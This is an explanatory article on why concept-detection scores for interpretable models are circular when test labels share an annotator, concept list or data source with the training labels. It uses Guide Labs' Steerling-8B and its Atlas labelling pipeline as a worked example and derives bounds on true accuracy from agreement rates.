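# Scoring interpretable models against labels from their own annotation pipeline

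## What a concept-detection score measures and when it is circular

A concept detector is any part of a machine-learning model, or any classifier applied to the model's internals, that outputs whether a named concept is present in an input, such as finance in a news story or a striped wing in a photograph of a bird. Researchers build these detectors so that people can follow what a model does in familiar terms, and mostly judge them by how often their outputs match a set of labels. That score is circular to the extent that the test labels come from the same annotator, concept list or data source as the training labels.

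Suppose a team wants to detect passages about finance and has a language model label several thousand passages. The labels are reliable except that the model marks every passage containing the word "bank" as finance, even when it refers to a river bank. The team trains a detector on most of the passages and holds out 1,000 for testing, of which 200 are about finance and another 30 mention a river bank. The detector has learned the rule about "bank", so it marks all 30 river passages as finance. It also makes ten other mistakes, missing six finance passages and wrongly marking four others as finance. Its output matches the labels on 990 of the 1,000 passages, so the team reports 99% accuracy, which counts the 30 misclassified river passages as correct.

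### Agreement, accuracy and related measures

The *reference label* is the label the team scores the detector against. The *annotation pipeline* is the process that produced that label, including the choice of texts, the concept list, the instructions, the annotator and any filtering. The team measured *agreement*, the share of cases in which the detector matches the reference label. Accuracy is the share of cases the detector gets right, and agreement is guaranteed to equal it only if the reference label is always right. Each river passage is a *shared error*, a case that counts as a success because the detector and the reference label are wrong in the same way.

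Other common measures have the same weakness. *Precision* is the share of the detector's positive answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of positive cases that it finds. Both change with the choice of labels:

| Measure | Against the labelling model's labels | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Precision | 98.2% | 85.1% |
| Recall | 97.4% | 97.0% |

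Recall hardly changes because the labelling model missed no finance text. Precision drops by thirteen points, but the overall match rate drops much less because the concept is rare. Accuracy generally has this weakness when one answer dominates. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 89% of the majority ratings are 5, so an annotator who always answers 5 scores 0.89.

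Many detectors output a number instead of a yes or no, and researchers often report their *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC needs no cut-off, but it still needs reference labels to identify the positive cases. If those labels count river banks as positive, a detector that gives river banks high numbers also gets a higher AUC.

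Suppose another team builds a detector that makes the same ten mistakes but classifies river banks correctly. It is right 99% of the time but agrees with the labels only 96% of the time, so it scores lower on the held-out test than the less accurate detector. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case from document search. If the top ten results of BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, defined which documents were relevant, BM25 would trivially get a perfect score.

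### Probes, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict a label. Training the probe does not change the model. Most probes are linear, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes them as measuring whether a concept is linearly decodable from the model's activations.

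A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) first predicts named concepts from the input and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone, so a user can inspect and correct them. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) note in *CBM-Bench* that researchers still judge these models mostly by concept accuracy and task accuracy.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without concept labels, so it cannot copy a labeller's errors during training. But labels are still used afterwards, when somebody names the features and tests the names.

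### Why holding out test examples is not enough

Holding out examples for testing is normal practice at every scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, reserved about 597,000 text chunks to test the concept annotator behind the language model Steerling-8B. Testing on held-out examples exposes memorising, because a detector that had only stored each training passage with its label would fail on new passages.

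Testing on held-out passages does not guard against systematic errors in the labels. *Do It Right!* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, separates systematic errors, which have a common cause in every instance, from random errors, which have no single root cause. A detector cannot predict random errors in the test labels, so they usually lower a good detector's score. But it can learn a systematic error from the training passages and repeat it on the held-out ones, whose labels contain the same error.

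Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to read a message and pick one of several named options, such as the department that should handle it. They replaced a fifth of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when the wrong labels were spread randomly over the other options, and by 7.4 points when each option's wrong labels all went to one similar option that is easily confused with it. These are single runs, and none separated the effect of consistent errors from the effect of similar options, but this result would be expected if the model learns consistent errors and averages out random ones. The drop in accuracy was visible only because the test labels did not contain the planted errors.

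A filter inside the annotation pipeline can miss the labelling model's errors. In Khan and Misri's pipeline, a language model wrote each message to fit an intended answer. The same model then picked an answer without seeing the intended one, and the pipeline kept the row only if the two matched. This removes rows on which the model contradicts itself but keeps any error that both passes make. Khan and Misri acknowledge that "accuracy here is agreement with that labeller".

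### What training and test labels can share

A *shared annotator* is a person, group or model that labels both the training and the test data. A model trained on the annotator's output counts as the same annotator because it can inherit the annotator's errors. Suppose the finance team gathers new test passages from another publisher and writes a new concept list, with "money and markets" in place of "finance". If the old labelling model applies the new list, it still puts river banks under "money and markets", even though only the annotator is the same. Sharing can be unintentional, and *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) warns that it can result from using the same underlying language model or merely a similar prompt.

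With a *shared taxonomy*, training and test labels use the same concept list and definitions. Suppose the team's definition of finance includes lotteries. It hires careful human annotators who had no part in the training labels to label passages from a new publisher. They follow the definition and mark lottery stories as finance, and so does the detector. *Antipatterns in Software Classification Taxonomies* (2022) catalogues defects in category lists, such as missing categories, overlapping categories, and distinct domains joined into one. Labels that follow a defective list cannot reveal these defects.

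*What are They Thinking?* (2026) used new annotators with an existing taxonomy. Four people independently labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy, guided by the project's own definition of each concept. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for both concepts. This is good evidence that people can apply the definitions consistently, but it cannot show whether the definition of envy captures envy.

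With a *shared distribution*, training and test inputs come from the same source or generator, so a cue that happens to accompany a concept in training also accompanies it in the test data. For example, every finance story in the corpus might come from a newswire that prints a stock symbol in the first line, and the detector might have learned to look for the symbol. Even if outside experts with their own concept list labeled the held-out stories flawlessly, the detector would score near 100%, but it would miss a private letter about a mortgage. The labels are all correct, so this is not a shared error. The score correctly measures accuracy on that corpus and is misleading only as an estimate of accuracy on texts in general.

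Often all three occur together. Khan and Misri's training and test rows share a generator, a screening pass, nine categories and a set of answer options. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, varied the annotator and the distribution separately. They trained probes on labels from GPT-5 mini to flag false answers by language models. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabelled a sample of the test answers under the same correctness criterion, their main detector's mean AUC fell by 0.018. When they kept GPT-5 mini as the judge but tested on a question set absent from training, it fell by an average of 0.036. The two figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but the data source seems to have mattered more than the judge for this detector.

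### Contamination, leakage and causal use

Circular scoring is easy to confuse with contamination, in which test material reaches a model through its training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only the direct type, where the test items themselves were in the training data. The finance detector had not been exposed to its test passages. Using new, secret passages would prevent direct contamination, but the finance score would be just as circular if the same labelling model labelled them. Dietz and colleagues also list circularity and test-set leaks as separate failures. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination, meaning new items that follow a pattern familiar from training, overlaps with shared distribution.

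Leakage has a technical meaning for CBMs. It is information about the final task that the concept scores carry beyond what the named concepts express. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the condition for one concept as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the model's representation of the concept, C the concept's true value, Y the task label, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model improves its prediction of the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team within the concept "young". This can happen with flawless concept labels. Conversely, a bottleneck that copied the labelling model's yes-or-no labels exactly would show no leakage at all. In practice evaluators, Alshami and colleagues among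 them, use the reference labels as C, and if Ĉ and C are identical the two sides are equal. So a clean leakage result says nothing about shared errors.

A third confusion is to assume that a model uses whatever information a probe finds in it. Belinkov (2021) raised this question in *Probing Classifiers*, and probe accuracy cannot settle it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a true/false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features and switched off groups of them. Switching off features important to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Conversely, in the image models that *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined, some middle-layer activations influenced the model's object count although probes could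 barely read the count from them.

Even with better labels, a concept-detection score does not show whether a model uses the concept. Testing that with an intervention would not show whether the score is circular. Suppose a feature labeled "finance" actually responds to the word "bank". Switching it off might change the model's output a great deal, but the label would still be wrong.

### A matter of degree

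How much a circular score overstates accuracy depends on how often the reference labels are wrong and how many of those errors the detector repeats. In Fujikawa and Sato's relabelling, every method lost between 0.013 and 0.024 of AUC on average, and the top methods stayed in the same order. Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, found a much larger drop for subject classifiers of scientific records. For fine-grained subjects, their micro-F1, which combines precision and recall over all labels, was about 0.54 on labels from the routine indexing process but about 0.03 on independently verified ones.

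Neither drop measures only shared error. Vasquez found that the classifiers' rankings of subjects were still somewhat informative under the independent labels, so part of the drop may come from the classifiers' yes/no thresholds. In Fujikawa and Sato's data, the largest losses were on biomedical questions, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-5 mini towards partly correct lists. The two judges read the same criterion differently, and it is not obvious that the first judge was the one in error.

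Circularity also does not show that a detector is bad. Dietz and colleagues took the 60 best document-search systems from a 2024 evaluation campaign and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to grade relevance. The re-sorted results were better by human judgement, so building the evaluator into the systems improved them. When Umbrela graded the re-sorted results, twelve of the systems rose above 0.95 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, but human judges put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela's grades and the human grades ordered about 8% of system pairs differently before the re-sorting and 18% after.

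Circularity limits the conclusions that the score can support, and this tends to matter most near the top of the scale, where developers compare their best detectors. An independent language model disagreed with 3.5% of Khan and Misri's test labels, and they conclude that accuracies within 3.5 percentage points of the ceiling "cannot be told apart from a perfect model".

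## Tracing where the labels came from

How circular a score is depends on what the training and test labels share, so an evaluator has to find out where both came from. A *label lineage* is a record of which model, person, concept list and dataset contributed to each label. An evaluator can usually reconstruct it from a paper's data section and appendices.

### What to record

Four things need a lineage: the training labels, the test labels, the concept names, and the ratings of any judge. A judge is a person or model that rates a detector's output directly, without comparing it with stored labels. For each of the four, the evaluator writes down:

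- the data source, meaning the texts or images and the way somebody selected them
- the concept list, with its definitions, version and author
- the annotator, meaning the people or the exact model, and their instructions
- the filters, meaning every rule that dropped, merged or capped labels, and whoever applied it
- derived models, meaning any model in the chain that learned from another annotator's output, traced back to that annotator

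The evaluator then compares the records and marks every entry that occurs in more than one.

Derived models are easy to overlook because they have their own names. If the finance team trained a small classifier on its labelling model's output and then used that classifier to label new test passages, the two models would count as one annotator.

If the developers have not documented an entry, the evaluator should write "not stated" rather than assume it is independent. A marked entry shows where a shared error could go unnoticed, but not how many such errors there are.

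### How Atlas labels text

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, is a language model with a built-in concept bottleneck. Before the model predicts a word, a layer represents its internal state as a mix of 33,732 named concepts, about 101,000 unnamed ones that the model discovered during training, and a remainder. Steerling-8B is a good worked example because Guide Labs has documented its annotation pipeline, Atlas, in detail, including the judges' prompts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes three stages in the pipeline.

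Guide Labs began with 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. It split them into 44 million chunks, most about a paragraph long. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight language model, then gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "pokemon" or "fishing-techniques". Guide Labs chose Mistral mainly because it kept to the required format over millions of prompts. A smaller candidate, Qwen2.5-7B, "performed better semantically" but often returned the wrong number of fields.

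In the second stage, Guide Labs turned the 14 million distinct tags into concepts. It grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and had Mistral rate how coherent each cluster was, from 1 to 10. Guide Labs kept a cluster only if it scored at least 9 for the tags nearest its centre, 8 for a random sample and 7 for the tags furthest out, which ruled out about 17,000 clusters. Mistral then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, based on 50 to 100 of its tags. Guide Labs merged near-duplicates, using another model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to measure how similar the names and descriptions were. This left about 33,600 content concepts, to which the company added about 126 labels for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to AI alignment.

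Each chunk inherits its content concepts from its tags. In *Atlas*, Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) give the example of a passage about the wobble of icy moons, which received the concept "Mathematical modeling" because one of its tags, "theoretical-analysis", belongs to that concept. Atlas clusters each distinct tag once, without the text around it, so a tag leads to the same concept wherever it occurs. If Mistral gave "theoretical-analysis" to an essay on literary theory, the essay would also receive the concept "Mathematical modeling". A consistent error like the one about "bank" could enter the labels this way.

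In the third stage, Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, the Atlas annotator, to predict these inherited concepts from the text alone. Guide Labs built the annotator on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and trained it on about 2.3 million chunks. The annotator then labelled the pretraining corpus of about 11 billion chunks, and Steerling-8B learned its named concepts from those labels.

The labels are positive-only. They list concepts that a chunk contains, so an unlisted concept may be absent from the chunk, or the annotator may have missed it.

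### Steerling-8B's lineage

The table shows where the labels came from. The held-out labels are those Guide Labs used to measure concept detection in the June 2026 paper, and the judge is the language model that rated Atlas's labels.

| Entry | Training labels | Held-out labels | Concept names | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Pretraining corpus | Held-out chunks, source not stated | Tags from 44 million sampled chunks | Chunks from the same sample |
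| Concept list | Atlas | Atlas | Atlas | Atlas |
| Annotator | Atlas annotator | Atlas annotator | Mistral | Mistral |
| Filters | Mistral's coherence ratings, merging, a cap on labels per chunk | Same as training | Mistral's coherence ratings, merging | A rating of 2 out of 5 counts as success |
| Derived models | Annotator learned from Mistral's tags | Same as training | None | None |

All of these labels use the same concept list, so they can't be used to find a concept missing from it. A concept could be missing because Mistral never produced a tag for it or because its cluster was among the 17,000 that failed. Guide Labs tried to avoid the first problem by asking for many overlapping tags, since duplicates can be merged later but "absent concepts cannot be recovered downstream".

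The last row shows that the annotator depends on the judge, even though the annotator is a Qwen model and the judge is Mistral. The annotator learned its content concepts from Mistral's tags, and Mistral also filtered and named the clusters. Guide Labs names the judge in an appendix, so a reader of the main results could easily miss the overlap.

Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is also used twice, as the basis of the annotator and to measure similarity when merging concepts. If that model cannot distinguish two concepts, Atlas has probably merged them, so a test against Atlas's labels would not count confusing them as an error.

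### Who labelled the data behind the 96.2% AUC

Guide Labs reports in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2% "on a held-out validation dataset". The company does not state who labelled that dataset, where the negative cases came from, or how it combined results for thousands of concepts into one figure, a choice that can change an AUC considerably.

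The labels probably came from Atlas. Two months earlier, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) measured concept detection in Guide Labs' models as AUC against "ground-truth annotations". The training labels came from Atlas, and the company's later paper calls Atlas's labels ground truth. The concept list more certainly came from Atlas, because the known concepts are the ones in its library, which Guide Labs built after finding no suitable library elsewhere. Even if someone else labelled the validation data, they must have used Atlas's concepts. The lineage entry should read "concept list: Atlas; annotator: not stated, probably Atlas".

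The negative cases matter because Atlas confirms only that a concept is present. Unless somebody checked which concepts were absent, the evaluators must have treated unlabelled chunks as negatives. The model would then lose credit whenever it correctly found a concept that the annotator had missed.

Ismail and colleagues also trained probes on the concept part of the model and on the residual part, and found a higher AUC for the concept part. They read this as a sign that the concept part carries information that the residual part lacks. That may be true, but training had pushed the concept part to reproduce Atlas's labels, including the wrong ones. If the probes' test labels also came from Atlas, some of the advantage could come from predicting Atlas's mistakes.

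The source of any labels called "ground truth" needs tracing. Monson (2026) uses the phrase in *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* for labels from an improved version of the Atlas pipeline. The dataset covers 95 million chunks of educational web text with 16,790 concepts, and anyone can download it. If a team trained a detector on one part of the dataset and tested it on another, the two parts would share an annotator, a taxonomy and a distribution.

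### What the concept loss measures

For the June paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs measured detection by a concept loss and stated where the labels came from. Steerling-8B gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability pₜ that it expresses a given concept. The probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk is then

P = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − pₜ).

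With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 on two tokens and zero on the rest, P is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The loss compares P with Atlas's label y, which is 1 if Atlas assigned the concept and 0 if it did not:

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)].

The training objective adds this up over all named concepts. The metric applies the same formula to held-out chunks that Atlas annotated.

Guide Labs explains that a low loss means the model identifies concepts in new text "in the same way it learned to identify them during training", which precisely describes agreement with its training labels. The loss fell as the company trained larger models with more computing power, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports in its August version that "the model predicts concepts more accurately". The falling loss shows only that larger models reproduce Atlas's labels more closely. They are also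 more accurate if Atlas is usually right, but the loss cannot show whether it is.

The loss can also penalise a correct answer. Suppose a chunk discusses inflation, the annotator missed it, and the model gives the concept a probability of 0.9. With the right label, the loss for that concept would be 0.11, but with Atlas's label it is 2.30. Guide Labs recognised this problem when it evaluated the annotator, and declined to rely on precision because a correct prediction without a matching label would count as a false positive. The concept loss has the same weakness, so it could hide some of a better model's improvement.

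Steerling-8B's concept loss was about 0.002. That figure is hard to interpret by itself because most concepts are absent from most chunks, so a model can achieve a low loss by predicting absence.

Two of the company's other metrics need no concept labels and are not circular in this sense, but neither shows whether a concept has the right name. One measures the statistical overlap between named and discovered concepts. The other measures how much of each prediction passes through concepts of either kind, which was about 88% for Steerling-8B.

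### Ratings by a language model and by people

Guide Labs also checked Atlas's labels directly. A judge read a chunk along with its assigned concepts and rated each concept from 1 to 5. The company counted a 2 as success, although the prompt defines 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related". It set the bar low because it wanted Atlas to pick up minor topics, and it also published the average ratings.

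| What the judge rated | Ratings | Mean | Chunks averaging 2 or more | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 99.9% | 50 chunks |
| Concepts inherited from the tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 99.7% | 50 chunks |
| Concepts predicted by the annotator | 4.93 million | 2.94 | 95.5% | None in the June paper |

The last row matters most for Steerling-8B, because the annotator produced the labels that the model learned from. The row's mean of 2.94 is just below "moderately present". The 95.5% is based on chunk averages, which can hide wrong labels. A chunk with four concepts rated 4, 3, 1 and 1 averages 2.25 and passes, even though two of its labels are wrong.

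The judge was Mistral, which had also written the tags. It could still detect errors introduced later by the clustering or the annotator, and the fall from 3.50 to 2.94 suggests that it did. The prompt reserves the lowest rating for texts that only use related vocabulary, which would cover a passage about river banks labelled as finance. But if Mistral mistagged a certain kind of passage, it may well make the same error when judging. Khan and Misri's filter had the same limitation.

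The judge also rated only the concepts that Atlas had assigned, about eight per chunk in the last row, so it could not find any that Atlas missed. An annotator that gave each chunk only its most obvious concept would probably get a higher mean than 2.94 while missing nearly everything else. Finding missed concepts requires checking a sample of chunks that Atlas did not label with them.

Monson and colleagues reported better results earlier, with about 97% of the annotator's predictions succeeding and scores mostly between 3.5 and 4.3. They measured this on the 2.3 million chunks used to train the annotator, whereas the mean of 2.94 comes from about 597,000 held-out chunks. Some of the difference may therefore be because the annotator does better on text it was trained on, though Guide Labs may also have changed the annotator in between. Monson and colleagues describe the comparison as one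 with human ratings, but it is unlikely that people rated 2.3 million chunks. According to the June paper, the language model did the large-scale rating.

People rated the tags and the inherited concepts on 50 chunks each. Their ratings tracked the judge's but were about 0.4 points higher, and Guide Labs concludes that the judge's scores are, if anything, conservative. This is reasonable evidence that Mistral was not more generous than people on average. But at an average of about four inherited concepts per chunk, 50 chunks contain only about 200 concept labels, and the library has more than 33,000 concepts. The June paper reports no human ratings of the annotator's own predictions, and Monson and colleagues do not say how many of their ratings of those predictions came from people.

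### The blind naming study

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs acknowledges that a language-model judge cannot settle whether people would understand the concepts, because the judge might rate a machine-written name as coherent even if no person would recognise the concept behind it. The company therefore ran a two-phase study with human annotators.

For each of 100 concepts, it compiled a list of characteristic words. It ranked the words by *lift*, which compares how common a word is in chunks with the concept and in all chunks:

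lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

In the first phase, nine people saw only these lists. They named each one and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Of their ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2, so the words were usually recognisable as a concept, but a substantial minority of lists were unclear.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know who or what had written each name, and nobody rated names they had written themselves. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human names 3.50. Names taken from similar concepts averaged less, with 2.72 for concepts with similar descriptions and 2.08 for neighbours in a library classification. In direct comparisons, Atlas's name beat a human one with probability 0.62.

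This is good evidence that Mistral can name a word list at least as well as these annotators. The raters scored the names of other concepts much lower, so they were evidently not just approving whatever sounded plausible. The annotators were not always experts in the concept's field, which may have weakened the human names. Guide Labs also notes that the study validates the naming method, "not every concept individually", and that users may need further checks for their own fields.

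The study did not test whether a concept is present in a text. The word lists come from chunks to which Atlas had already assigned the concept, and a list can look right when many of the assignments are wrong. In the finance example, the labelling model marks 230 of 1,000 passages as finance, including 30 about river banks. A word that occurs only in marked passages, such as "mortgage", has a lift of 1,000/230, or about 4.3. "Bank" has the same lift, because the model marks every passage that contains it. If "river" occurs in the 30 mislabelled passages and in 20 others, its lift is (30/230) / (50/1,000), or about 2.6, well below that of "mortgage" and "bank". People who read the top of the list would call the concept "finance" and give that name a high rating, although 13% of the labels are wrong.

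### Where Guide Labs used the same judge again

Guide Labs cites the naming study to support another metric, known concept alignment. For each concept, it takes the tokens that the concept most strongly promotes in Steerling-8B's output and asks a judge how well they match the concept's name and description. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5. The judge is again Mistral, and its prompt describes the name as "human-assigned", although Mistral wrote the names of the content concepts.

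Guide Labs argues that the study justifies using a language model in place of human judges, because people recognised the concepts and approved of the names. But the study compared names with one another and did not compare Mistral's ratings with people's. Late in training, the company also taught Steerling-8B to produce a concept's high-lift words when that concept is amplified. It calculated those words from chunks of training data tagged with the concept, so this training may have raised the alignment score.

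Mistral also judged the steering tests, in which the researchers amplified a concept to see whether it appeared in the generated text. On 72 random concepts, before the additional training, steering scored 1.07 out of 2 for the concept's presence, compared with 0.91 when the researchers put the concept's name and description in the prompt. Human ratings of a sample of these texts and token lists would show how reliable Mistral's judgements are.

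## Calculating how much shared errors can inflate a score

An evaluator can't count shared errors from a label lineage, but if they can also estimate how often the reference labels are wrong, they can calculate how far a detector's accuracy may be from its score. Sometimes the same numbers prove that the detector and the labels share errors.

### The agreement formula

Suppose every label is a yes or a no. Let d be the detector's error rate, r the error rate of the reference labels, and b the share of cases that both get wrong. At least one of them is wrong on d + r − b of the cases, because adding d and r counts the joint errors twice. Both are therefore right on 1 − d − r + b. They also match whenever both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give, so

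agreement = 1 − d − r + 2b.

In the finance example, the labelling model is wrong on 3% of the passages, the detector is wrong on 4%, and both are wrong on the 3% that mention river banks. The formula gives 1 − 0.04 − 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.99, the score the team reported.

The detector's accuracy is 1 − d, so the score overstates accuracy by 2b − r, which is positive if the detector repeats more than half of the reference's errors and negative if it repeats fewer than half. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) contains the same relation and a four-case example in which the overstatement is zero. The reference is wrong on two of the cases and the classifier repeats one of those errors, so agreement and accuracy are equal, at 50%. The overstatement is largest, at r, when the detector repeats all of the reference's errors, as the finance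 detector does.

If the errors are independent, meaning the detector is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the reference is, then b = d × r. The score minus the detector's accuracy is then −r(1 − 2d), so the score understates the accuracy of any detector that is right more than half the time. For example, if the detector and reference are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases, eight points below the detector's accuracy. If they are wrong on the same 10%, they agree on 100%.

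### Bounds on the detector's accuracy

An evaluator usually knows the agreement and may have an estimate of r, but does not know b. That is still enough to bound the detector's error rate.

Suppose a detector agrees with its reference labels on 96% of cases, and 15% of those labels are wrong. That error rate is plausible. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in the interpretation of satellite images. The detector and the reference disagree on 4% of cases, and in each of those exactly one of them is wrong. If it is always the detector, the detector also repeats all of the reference's errors and is wrong on 4% + 15% = 19% of cases. If it is always the reference, the detector repeats only the reference's remaining errors and is wrong on 15% − 4% = 11% of cases.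 Its true accuracy is therefore between 81% and 89%, and the score of 96% overstates it by at least seven points.

In general, the detector's error rate lies between

|(1 − agreement) − r| and (1 − agreement) + r.

Both limits follow from the formula, because b cannot be negative or exceed either d or r. The limits also hold for labels with more than two options, although the formula does not, because two wrong answers can then differ from each other.

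The table applies the bounds to a score of 96%.

| Share of reference labels that are wrong | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy | Fewest shared errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 98% | 0% |
| 4% | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 86% | 94% | 6% |
| 15% | 81% | 89% | 11% |
| 20% | 76% | 84% | 16% |

A perfect detector agrees with the reference exactly when the reference is right, so it scores 1 − r. This qualifies Khan and Misri's conclusion that accuracies within 3.5 points of the ceiling are indistinguishable from a perfect model's. If exactly 3.5% of their labels were wrong, a perfect model would score 96.5%, and a model that scored 99% would have to be wrong on at least 2.5% of cases.

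An extra assumption can narrow the range. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, defines a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the test is at least as likely to make the same error as to avoid it. Then b is at least half of r, and accuracy cannot exceed agreement. In one example, the test agrees with a 90% accurate reference on 90% of cases. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and the assumption lowers the upper limit to 90%. The assumption is easy to defend for a detector trained on labels from the same annotator that labelled its test set, so the detector's reported score is best read as an upper limit on its accuracy.

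### The ceiling test

With independent errors, the agreement formula becomes

agreement = (1 − r) − d(1 − 2r).

If r is below one half, the subtracted term cannot be negative, so agreement cannot exceed 1 − r when errors are independent. In the example above, the reference is 85% accurate and the detector agrees with it on 96% of cases, so their errors are not independent. The detector disagrees with the reference on only 4% of cases, so it must share at least 11 of every 15 errors in the reference.

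A detector can score below the ceiling even when its errors are not independent of the reference's. Suppose a detector is wrong on 20% of cases, including all 10% on which the reference is wrong. It agrees with the reference on 90% of cases, which is exactly the ceiling. A detector that repeats all the reference's errors would exceed the ceiling only if it were wrong on fewer than 20% of cases.

The test can also give a false alarm when a concept is rare. Suppose the concept is present in 10% of texts and the annotator misses four fifths of them, so that 8% of the labels are wrong and the ceiling is 92%. A detector that labels every text "absent" agrees with the annotator on 98% of the texts. Both miss the same texts because both are bad at finding positives, even though the detector copied nothing from the annotator. Errors can be independent among the positive cases and among the negative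 cases without b being equal to d × r overall. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises an earlier paper for overlooking this distinction. Before treating a score above the ceiling as a sign of a common source of error, the evaluator should check that the reference is right more often than not on positives and negatives separately.

### Estimating the reference's error rate

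The value of r has to come from outside the annotation pipeline. It cannot be estimated by having the labelling model check its own labels, and using a second model that makes similar errors is not much better. Suppose two labellers are each wrong on 15% of cases, including 12% where both are wrong. They disagree on only 6% of cases. An evaluator who took 6% as the error rate would calculate that a detector that agrees with 96% of the labels is between 90% and 98% accurate, when the correct range is 81% to 89%.

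An evaluator cannot get r from agreement rates either. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, point out that if every true answer were reversed and every error rate replaced by one minus itself, the classifiers would agree just as often. To choose between the two possibilities, they assume that most classifiers do better than chance. They also use logical constraints. If a classifier puts a phrase under both "city" and "animal", at least one answer is wrong. An evaluator can likewise use contradictory labels on mutually exclusive concepts to find a minimum for the reference's errors without relabelling anything, though this misses errors that don't cause a contradiction.

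Obradović considers the objection that measuring a reference requires a better reference, which in turn requires another. In medicine, biopsies and autopsies can end this regress. They are too invasive or too late for routine use, but they can show how often the usual test is wrong. For concept labels, people outside the pipeline can do the same by judging a random sample slowly and carefully.

The sample need not be large. If experts find 30 wrong labels among 200, the 95% confidence interval for r is roughly 10% to 20%. Across that interval, the bounds put the accuracy of a detector with 96% agreement between 76% and 94%, a wide range that still excludes the reported score. The sample has to come from the test set or very similar material, because the same annotator may do much better on news than on poetry. An evaluator who has both the sample and the detector's outputs should score the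 detector on the sample instead. The bounds are most useful to readers of published results, who often have only a score and somebody else's audit of the labels.

### Sensitivity and specificity for a rare concept

Overall agreement is not very informative for a rare concept, so evaluators also report *sensitivity*, another name for recall, and *specificity*, the share of negative cases that the detector correctly marks as negative. Foody gives an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. Sensitivity and specificity are both 80% for the classifier and both 90% for the reference. The reference labels 90 of the 100 positive cases as positive, but it also labels 90 of the 900 negative cases as positive, so half of its positive labels are wrong. The right half of the table below applies the same rates to a concept present in 1% of cases.

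| Measure | Present in 10%: truth | Independent errors | Shared errors | Present in 1%: truth | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% | 90% | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% | 80% | 25% | 99% |
| Specificity | 80% | 79% | 89% | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Precision | 31% | 35% | 65% | 4% | 13% | 52% |

In the "shared errors" columns, the classifier repeats every error in the reference. Sensitivity and precision depend on how rare the concept is, but accuracy follows the agreement formula and does not. For the 1% concept, only one in 26 of the classifier's positive answers is right, but more than half of them match the labels. Precision is slightly too high even with independent errors, because the reference marks many negative cases as positive and the classifier marks some of the same cases positive by chance. Independent errors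 therefore lower agreement, but they do not lower every measure.

Foody also simulated a classifier that was no better than a coin toss and shared all the errors of its reference, which was wrong in 30% of cases. By the agreement formula, it would score 80%. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.65, although the correct value is 0. Some researchers recommend this measure because a high value is supposed to require good performance on both classes.

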